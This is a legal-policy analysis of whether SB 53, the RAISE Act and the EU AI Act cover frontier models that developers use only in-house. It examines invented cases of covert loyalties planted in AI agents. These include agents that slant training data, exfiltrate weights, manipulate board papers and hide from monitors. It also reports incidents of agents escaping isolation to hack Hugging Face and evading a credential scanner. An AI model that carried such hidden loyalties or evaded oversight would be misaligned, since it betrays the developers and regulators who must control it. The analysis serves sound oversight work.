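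Even a well-designed audit could warn the wrong person. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors share full reports with boards and company executives, while the public might see a summary. That makes sense when executives want to fix a problem, but in case B it would tell the chief executive what the reviewer had found and missed. The reviewer could instead report first to independent directors or a regulator, and the contract should prevent the chief executive from ending the review early.

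A reviewer can also compare records that different people keep. If the chief executive had an unexplained training run deleted from the official list, it might still appear in the computing cluster's usage records, a cloud provider's bill or an engineer's messages. To hide the run, someone would have to alter all of these consistently, which requires more conspirators or unusually wide access. Copies would be harder still to alter if they were sent outside the company automatically when the records were created.

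This works best against a large and complicated operation. Planting a narrow loyalty might take only a little extra training, which a reviewer could easily miss among a frontier developer's thousands of experiments. In case C, the best evidence might come from an employee who had seen the system prompt, if that employee could reach the reviewer without going through the chief executive.

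## What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require for internal use

A reviewer looking for a covert loyalty needs records that the developer controls, so it matters whether a law requires the developer to share them. Two American states have laws that expressly cover internal use. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses much of the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

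Both laws require large developers to tell a state office about dangers from models that no customer has seen. But the laws are about catastrophes, and the loyalties in cases A to D could do a lot of damage without causing one.

### Who has to comply

SB 53's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines this as a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

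This definition applies whether or not the company releases the model, and it counts the computation used in later training. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model, which is below the threshold, and another 3 × 10²⁵ to turn it into a research agent. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it, so the agent is a frontier model even if only employees use it.

Most of SB 53 does not cover models below its training-compute threshold. Case C would therefore fall outside most of the law if the assistant that drafts the board papers took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, whatever the assistant did. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warn that more efficient training could put riskier models below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but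 can only recommend changes.

### Why internal use isn't "deployment"

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. A company's own employees are not third parties on any ordinary reading, so their use of the model isn't deployment. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count either, so a developer could send a model to a testing organisation like SecureBio without deploying it. The text doesn't settle whether a parent or sister company is a third party.

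The definition matters because a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. If the model stays in-house, the developer doesn't have to publish any of this.

### The published framework

The main public duty that covers internal use requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that SB 53 holds a company to whatever it writes in the framework but doesn't prescribe particular standards or methods.

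Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Section 22757.12(a)(4) requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long or how much people use the model, how far they rely on its output, or how closely the company has integrated it. These measures can conflict. Two hundred engineers might try a model for an hour a week, while a chief executive's office uses another for four board papers a year. The first model gets far more use, but the board papers may matter more to the company.

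The vague word "extensively" appears only in (a)(4), so it leaves unclear only when a developer has to stop and review its safeguards before letting more staff rely on a model. The duty in (a)(10) and the duty to send summaries to the state apply to internal use of any extent. A developer could define "extensively" in its framework and would then have to follow that definition.

Another provision, section 22757.12(a)(7), applies more directly to planting a loyalty. It requires the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The infiltrator in case A is an internal party making an unauthorised modification. But in case B, the chief executive could argue that the order authorised the modification.

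A well-written framework could prevent that argument. For example, it could require two people who don't report to the chief executive to approve every training run on a frontier model. If the chief executive skipped the approval, the company would be violating its own framework, and the state could seek a penalty even if the model had harmed nobody. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to adopt such a rule, and the chief executive may have final authority over what the framework contains.

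### Summaries for the Office of Emergency Services

Section 22757.12(d) requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". The developer chooses the alternative schedule and only has to tell Cal OES in writing.

The section refers to "any assessment" but does not itself require one, so a developer that made none in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. It would still have to reconcile this with its framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use.

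Kwon and Casper's main objection is that the state receives summaries, not the evaluation data behind them, and has no independent way to check them. A company that ran 600 tests could send a three-page summary. This is a serious weakness in cases B and D, because the people with something to hide could decide what the summary includes. In case A, the company might be honest and still fail to report the loyalty, because it doesn't know about it.

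The summaries are also confidential. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know", and they are exempt from California's public records law. This makes sense because a detailed account of how a model avoided monitoring could help an attacker. But a former employee or an independent researcher can't read a summary and point out what is missing.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send and to publish anonymised information about them every year from 2027. It does not require Cal OES to review the internal-use summaries or publish anything about them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality that developers file even when nothing has changed, unless Cal OES analyses them in a way that improves its understanding of the risks.

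SB 53 also doesn't require developers to create logs of internal use or a list of training runs, which are the records a reviewer would most want. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this doesn't help if the developer never wrote the relevant information down.

### What a developer has to report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form has to cover whether the incident involved internal use. Four kinds of event count:

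- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of model weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

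Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar. A serious incident in July 2026 shows how high it may be. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. Most of the agents were instances of an unreleased internal model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

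An incident like this counts only if it injures someone, causes enormous losses or meets the test for deception. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September called for experts to consider adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition. This suggests that the definition does not already clearly cover them.

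The case of OpenAI's long-horizon model is harder to judge, because splitting a login credential to get it past a scanner looks like a deceptive way around a control. OpenAI would have had to report this only if the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company makes that judgement first. Incident reports are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders couldn't use that law to get a copy and find out what OpenAI decided.

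### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is limited to $1 million per violation. That maximum is just under 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The company owes the penalty, so a chief executive who had ordered a covert loyalty wouldn't have to pay it personally.

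Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If nobody outside the company has used a model, journalists have little to report and the Attorney General has little reason for suspicion, so enforcement would depend mainly on whistleblowers.

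### Employees who report their leaders

SB 53's whistleblower rules are probably its most useful provisions against a loyalty that the chief executive ordered. They protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The developer may not stop such an employee from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or retaliate against one who does. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

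A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The company must normally share internal reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. If an engineer reported the chief executive in case B, the law therefore wouldn't require the company to pass the report on to the chief executive. However, it doesn't expressly forbid the chief executive from reading the report.

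An engineer who prepares training data may not be a covered employee under SB 53's whistleblower protections, because the engineer may not be responsible for managing safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but without all the special procedures.

The employee making the report must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. An engineer who knows only that the chief executive secretly gets better treatment from the research agent may not have reasonable cause to believe either. If the company's framework had a clear rule about training runs, the engineer could report a violation without having to predict a catastrophe.

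### Cases A to D

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions covert loyalties, so this section offers an analysis of the statutory text, not settled law. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

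The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

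Case A, where an infiltrator makes a research agent loyal to a foreign state, fits this definition best. If the agent secretly sent the company's weights abroad, it would be evading the developer's control, and a person who did the same could be guilty of theft. The amount of harm is harder to establish, even if the weights are worth $2 billion. Both laws count intangible property, but the company would still have its own copy, and neither law counts a fall in the value of its shares. The agent could also leak research notes in small pieces over eight months, which would be hard to describe as one incident.

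The infiltrator's changes to the weights would not by themselves be a critical safety incident, because nobody would have died or been injured. If the agent hid its transfers from the company's monitors, the company might have to report deception. However, the reporting deadline starts at discovery, so the company would never have to report a loyalty that stayed hidden.

In case B, engineers have made the research agent loyal to the chief executive. If it only slants training data and gives the chief executive's projects more computing power, its actions would not obviously lead to 50 deaths or a $1 billion loss. A regulator who found Forethought's coup scenario convincing could argue that a chain of loyal models creates a risk of mass violence. But the regulator would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and material, and connect it to one of the listed acts.

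The clause on cyberattacks and violent crimes applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the chief executive directed a loyal model through every step of a cyberattack, the company could argue that the model had meaningful human oversight. The attack would still be a crime, but it might not meet this part of the definition.

Case C, in which an advisory model slants board papers, almost certainly falls outside both laws. In the earlier example, the slanted briefing steered the board towards a $3 billion loan at 9% interest. Over four years, the interest would come to $1.08 billion, above the threshold. But interest that a company agreed to pay is hard to describe as damage to or loss of property. The briefing also contained no false statements, so the loss would be hard to call theft by false pretence. Both laws would also exclude shareholders' losses if the decision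 made the share price fall.

In case D, a model covertly favours the company in material for regulators. The slanted material doesn't create a catastrophic risk, but it could violate the ban on misleading statements. If the three failed safety tests in the earlier example showed that a model can help people make a biological weapon, a summary for Cal OES that played them down would arguably be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban wouldn't apply to slanted material about something else, such as energy use.

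The good-faith exemption complicates case D. An employee might check the summary with reasonable care and sign it believing it was neutral. If nobody in management knew about the slant either, the company would have a strong defence. If an executive had ordered the slant, the company could hardly claim good faith, but the Attorney General would need evidence of the order, and Cal OES would have only the summary.

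### Whose control does the model evade?

A model that obeys the chief executive might not be "evading the control of its frontier developer." Both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. In case B, that person would ordinarily be the company, which acts through its employees and leaders. The chief executive could argue that the model remained under the developer's control because it did what the person in charge of the developer wanted.

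A company is legally separate from its chief executive, and the board supervises the chief executive on the company's behalf. A model that secretly serves the chief executive's private interests could therefore be evading the company's control with help from an insider. In fraud cases, American courts may similarly refuse to treat an executive's knowledge as the company's if the executive was acting entirely against the company, though they apply this exception narrowly.

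The argument for separating the two is fairly strong if the board didn't know about the loyalty. It is much weaker if the directors approved the loyalty and hid it only from staff and regulators, because the developer itself would then have chosen what the model does.

Both definitions of catastrophic risk also mention evading the control of a "user", a term that neither law defines. An engineer who asks the research agent for neutral training examples could be a user, and the agent would be evading the engineer's control if it secretly slanted them. This reading avoids having to decide who speaks for the company. But the incident category for deception mentions only deception against the developer, so a model could deceive every engineer at the company on the chief executive's orders without clearly triggering a report.

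Even if a regulator won these arguments, a covert loyalty wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk unless the regulator also showed a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Both laws give more weight to how much harm a model could do than to whom it serves.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that put New York's RAISE Act in its final form on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) summarises the amendment. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires the same kind of framework as SB 53 and repeats the undefined phrase about extensive internal use, but it differs from the California law in several other respects.

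| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Required of large developers, with renewal at least every two years |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
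| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Registration partly solves the problem of regulators not knowing which companies the law covers. A large developer must give its name, addresses and contact details, and a private company must also list anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register. However, developers don't have to list their models on the form, so, as Kwon and Casper point out, New York will know which companies are covered but not what they run internally.

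The RAISE Act's territorial limit could matter more for internal models than for released ones. A popular chatbot will almost certainly have users in New York, but an internal research agent might run in a Texas data centre and serve only engineers in San Francisco, and then the Act might not apply to it. If engineers in a New York office used the agent every day, the state could argue that the agent operated partly in New York.

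The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, which is a serious gap for case B. New York's general employment law still protects employees who report certain violations and dangers. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to set up an anonymous channel, and it has nothing like California's exception for reports about an officer or director.

The office that administers New York's RAISE Act can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, an advantage that could become important. It could perhaps ask developers to list the frontier models they use internally, or to provide more than a summary. Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53. The New York office may also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, whereas SB 53's provision on sharing reports covers only incidents and employee disclosures.

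National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's registration portal is open and that official guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will help the state office review developers' frameworks. The RAISE Act doesn't give the centre a right to examine a company's internal models, so its access may depend on the companies or on new rules.

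### SB 53's first year

California has a working reporting system, but the public can see little of what it receives. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but gives no filing figures. The annual reports on incidents and on employees' disclosures begin in 2027, and SB 53 doesn't require either to cover the internal-use summaries. Outsiders may therefore never learn how many summaries the state received or whether anyone questioned them.

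Enforcement should be easier to see, because the Attorney General has to go to court to collect a penalty. Newsom's announcements of September and November 2026 mention no penalty under SB 53, but these were about strengthening the law and aren't a full record of enforcement.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

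This is more optimistic than Americans for Responsible Innovation's view that SB 53 lacks verification. For internal models, the bill's text better supports the critics. SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES a right to inspect a model, question employees or demand the data behind a summary. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that an earlier version of the bill required third-party audits for some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

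Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that California go further by strengthening its capacity to evaluate AI, ensuring it receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. They count the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the important early choices. This could determine whether SB 53 reaches case B, because a vague promise of good governance is much harder to enforce than a rule about who approves a training run.

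Some of the study's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES. They know the subject well, but several now work for organisations with a direct interest in how California applies the law.

Newsom's expert group proposed larger changes on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. Outside testers could then examine a model that its developer never intends to release. The proposals would first need to become law, and the testers would still have to look for a covert loyalty.

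## Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only in-house

Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act doesn't expressly mention internal use, so whether it covers a model that never leaves its developer depends on how lawyers read a few definitions. The answer matters because the Act's duties are broader than those in the American laws and its fines are far larger. No known court ruling or official decision had settled the question by early December 2026.

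### Systems, models and the market

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose AI models inside them. European legislators added the rules for models late, while negotiating the draft, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The two sets of rules start to apply at different moments, which causes most of the uncertainty about internal use.

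Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a provider that places a system on the market or puts it into service in the Union. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If an American developer gives the 40 engineers in its Dublin office a coding agent that customers can't buy, then on a plain reading the company has put the agent into service. Pistillo points out that the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between outside users and a company's own staff.

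Covering an in-house model as an "AI system" under the Act does little by itself. The Act bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk systems such as those in border control, and requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. According to the European Commission's FAQ, other systems carry no obligations. An ordinary coding agent would usually be one of these.

The duties that could help expose a covert loyalty apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. An assistant trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at five times the Act's threshold, though most of SB 53 wouldn't cover it.

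However, these duties begin when the provider places the model "on the market". Article 3(9) defines this as first making the model available on the Union market, which Article 3(10) defines as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, paid or free. Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting a *model* into service. Article 3(63) also excludes a model from the definition of a general-purpose model while a company uses it for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market. The company could therefore argue that the Act regulates its Dublin agent as a system but doesn't regulate the model inside it.

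Pistillo has two replies. First, he suggests reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law expressly includes goods for a trader's own business. But he concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. His second reply, which is stronger, relies on Recital 97.

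### How Recital 97 links the two

Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". In the example, the company has put its agent, which contains its own model, into service in Dublin, so the model duties would apply.

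Pistillo argues that most of the important internal uses would meet this test, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much work. A model that the company hadn't built into any working system would remain outside the Act until release.

Under an exception in the same recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to any product or service it offers outsiders, provided the use doesn't affect anyone's rights. A research agent that writes much of the code for a company's products would be hard to describe as inessential. An assistant that drafts board papers would more plausibly qualify.

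But the recital then states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do. The natural reading is that this sentence, which directly follows the exception, withdraws it from the most capable models. On that reading, the Act would also cover the board assistant. A company could reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those the articles already impose, and that the articles impose none on a model it has never placed on the market. This reply is weaker, because the sentence would then have almost no effect.

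A more serious objection is that a recital has limited legal force. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but can't override it. Pistillo relies on this limit when he discusses Recital 109, which seems to give researchers a wider exemption than the articles do. A company could use the same limit against him, arguing that the articles define placing on the market as supply on the Union market, and that a recital can't extend this definition to a model used only by the company's own engineers in Dublin.

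Pistillo's position still holds against this objection if Recital 97 clarifies the definition instead of contradicting it. Article 3(10) covers supply for "use" as well as for distribution, so it could include a company's own use. The objection would also weaken the exception for internal processes, because that exception is in the recital and not in the articles.

He also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but never the general-purpose models inside them, it would regulate a company's weaker in-house tools and leave out the most capable ones. He admits that this might be consistent with a law that places lighter duties on models than on systems. That explanation is less convincing for models with systemic risk, because legislators wrote extra duties for them.

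### The exclusions for research

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system from the Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" it and began to use it. An AI developer might claim that everything it does in-house is research. Pistillo responds that "specifically" and "sole" require research to be the only purpose, both when the company builds the model and when it uses it. Recital 25 supports this reading, since it keeps systems that don't meet this test under the Act even if they are used for research and development.

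The Act doesn't define scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, between laboratory work under controlled conditions and research aimed at developing a product. By this standard, a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies could be exempt, but an agent that helps build the company's next commercial model could not. The Commission might interpret the term more broadly, for example by including AI research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

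A narrow exemption has drawbacks for researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act could make them liable for code and models published with their papers. If this is right, and the Act doesn't cover internal use, an academic who shares a model openly could face more legal risk than a company that uses a more powerful one only in-house.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "regarding" a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. If a company uses a research agent to help train the agent's successor, the work on the unfinished successor is exempt, but the agent itself is already in service. The OpenAI research model probably fell within this exclusion when it reached a public chatbot during its training in September 2026. The Act has no clear test for when staff have stopped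 trying out a model and started relying on it.

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities, but the article doesn't contain the word "sole". A company's best research argument is therefore that its agent's model isn't legally a general-purpose model, because the company uses the agent for development and has never placed it on the market. The exclusion ends once a model is placed on the market, so the argument fails if putting the agent into service counts as placing its model on the market, which again depends on Recital 97.

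### Use outside the Union

An American developer may have a better defence in its location than in the research exemption, but the Act has broad effect outside Europe, as Slaughter and May explain. It covers providers based anywhere if they place a model on the EU market or put a system into service there. Article 2(1)(b) also covers anyone in the Union who uses an AI system in their work, which could include the Dublin engineers. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act can apply to a system used abroad if someone uses its output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a research agent that runs outside Europe and sends its results to the developer's European staff.

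But Articles 2(1)(b) and 2(1)(c) cover systems, not models. The duties for models still apply only if the company places the model on the Union market, and Recital 97 helps meet that condition only when the company has put the system into service, which for in-house use means own use "in the Union". If a researcher in Paris reads a report by an agent in California, the agent may fall under the Act without any duties applying to its model. If nobody in Europe uses the agent or its output, the Act probably doesn't apply, even if the agent is helping to train a model for European customers.

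A company could arrange its work to stay outside the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how firms might avoid the Act's scope or fit within its exemptions, and uses the term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A developer might bar its European staff from using the agent. Those staff would lose a good tool, but the company might accept that to avoid regulatory oversight.

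It is harder to argue that an in-house agent falls outside the Act if the agent is closely related to a product. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company sells a chatbot in Europe and builds its research agent from the same run, the agent is arguably another version of a model that the Act already covers. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a company that trains a new base model and never releases anything built on it.

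The table applies both readings to some invented cases. All of the models are above the 10²⁵ threshold unless the table says otherwise.

| In-house use | If Recital 97 brings internal use within the model duties | If only supply to outsiders counts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Dublin use a coding agent to build products | Covered | Not covered |
| An assistant drafts board papers in Paris | Covered, if models with systemic risk can't use the exception for internal processes | Not covered |
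| A research agent and all its output stay in California | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Staff use an internal version of a chatbot that the company sells in Europe | Covered | Probably covered as part of the same model |
| Scientists build a small model only to study how deception arises | Exempt | Exempt |

### Where the question stands

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). The guidelines list the use of a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, which Pistillo cites in support of coverage. The example applies only if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the Union, conditions that mirror the exception in Recital 97. It therefore supports covering a research agent more strongly than covering a board assistant.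 The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face made this question urgent. Andrš (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a September article in Lawfare, that the Act may cover models that companies never release, and that companies can't assume otherwise. Her caution is appropriate, and Apollo Research also calls the question open. Under the current text, the case for coverage is good when European staff use a research agent to build products, and poor when a company keeps the agent and its output outside Europe.

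### What coverage would require

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail how to do this. Companies that don't sign the Code must show in another way that they comply. Anthropic has signed it, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

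Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They may develop, sell or use the model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also normally have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories would consider a research agent's work inside the company when assessing its risks.

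If the Act covers internal models, it would also help regulators learn that they exist. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that it will. Unlike New York's register, which lists developers, these notices concern particular models. But a company that believes its internal model is outside the Act won't send a notice.

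Even without Pistillo's argument, the duties cover a model's internal use if the company later releases the model. But if the duties depend on an eventual release, it is unclear whether they applied to GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI cancelled its launch. A rule that applied from the start of internal use would avoid this uncertainty.

Incident reporting under the Code is broader than under SB 53. A signatory has five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, even if nobody has been hurt. It has two days if the model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. As with SB 53, a loyalty that stayed hidden would not lead to a report.

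OpenAI informed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face incident. That alone doesn't show that the company accepted a legal duty to do so. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Whether an internal model needs a Model Report

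Under the Code, a company uses a Model Report to explain to the AI Office how a model behaves, what risks the company found, what it did about them and why it decided to go ahead. A regulator is most likely to learn something useful about a particular research agent from this document. The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company manages risk in general and might not mention the agent.

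Kwon and Casper conclude that companies owe detailed Model Reports when they place a model on the market, and that the Framework is the main document for internal systems. But they accept that the Act covers a general-purpose model once a company integrates it into a system. If coverage begins because integration counts as placing the model on the market, integration should arguably trigger a Model Report too. Otherwise, "placing on the market" would have one meaning for coverage and another for reporting, and the Act gives no obvious basis for the difference.

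Kwon and Casper may still be right about what companies will do. The Code requires a Model Report by the time of market placement. That deadline is easy to apply to a product with a launch date, but an internal agent often doesn't have one. A company that accepted Pistillo's argument in principle could still disagree with the AI Office about when its report was due.

Reports on released models could provide some of the missing information. In each report, the company must describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe at a high level how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. A report on a customer chatbot might therefore reveal that an unreleased agent will help train the next version. One sentence about "internal AI tools" might satisfy this requirement, but it would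 give the AI Office a reason to ask which tools.

### Cases A to D under the Code

The Code doesn't mention covert loyalties by name, and no regulator or court is known to have applied it to one. The Code requires signatories to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In that search, they must consider a model's propensities, such as misalignment with human intentions, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and collusion with other AI systems.

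A propensity alone isn't a systemic risk under the Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. This definition is vaguer than the American thresholds for casualties and losses, so it gives a regulator more discretion, but it may not cover a loyalty that affects only one company.

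Case A, where an infiltrator makes a research agent loyal to a foreign state, fits the Code well because the company has lost reliable control of the agent, and the agent's goals conflict with those of the people who direct it. The Code's security measures also cover insider threats and call for checking training data for tampering. If the company discovered that the agent had sent the model's weights abroad, it would have to report a serious breach within days.

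In case B, the engineers acted on the chief executive's orders and the agent does what a human intended, so the company could argue that nobody has lost control of it. It could similarly argue under SB 53 that the model hadn't evaded its developer. The better answer is that the company's other staff can no longer direct the agent reliably, because it secretly puts the chief executive's wishes first. If the agent passed its loyalty to later models and they worked together to preserve that loyalty, the propensity for collusion would also be relevant. A regulator might also treat secret control over a leading developer's models as a risk to society as a whole, but it would have to explain how the harm would spread beyond the company.

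The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four systemic-risk roles that signatories of the Code must assign internally: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, under the oversight of its management bodies. If independent directors oversee risk and receive the assurance team's findings directly, they could expose the loyalty in case B. If the chief executive controls the team's budget and reads its reports first, the chief executive could learn of an investigation through the same structure. A company that doesn't sign the Code has more freedom, because the Act doesn't require any particular internal governance.

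Harmful manipulation in the Code includes influencing high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it is relevant to case C. A frontier developer's directors could count as such decision-makers, and a model that slants their board papers would be influencing them without their knowledge. Influencing a vote on one board seat would still be hard to call a systemic risk, but the argument would be stronger if the vote were on whether to release a dangerous model.

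Article 5 of the Act could also apply to case C. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's list of questions describes this ban as particularly relevant to AI agents. The ban covers the use of a system in the Union, so it can apply even if the company hasn't placed the model on the market. The maximum fine is higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. But the ban would be hard to apply to a briefing like the one about the $3 billion investment, which contains every relevant fact, because a regulator would have to prove both the deception and significant harm.

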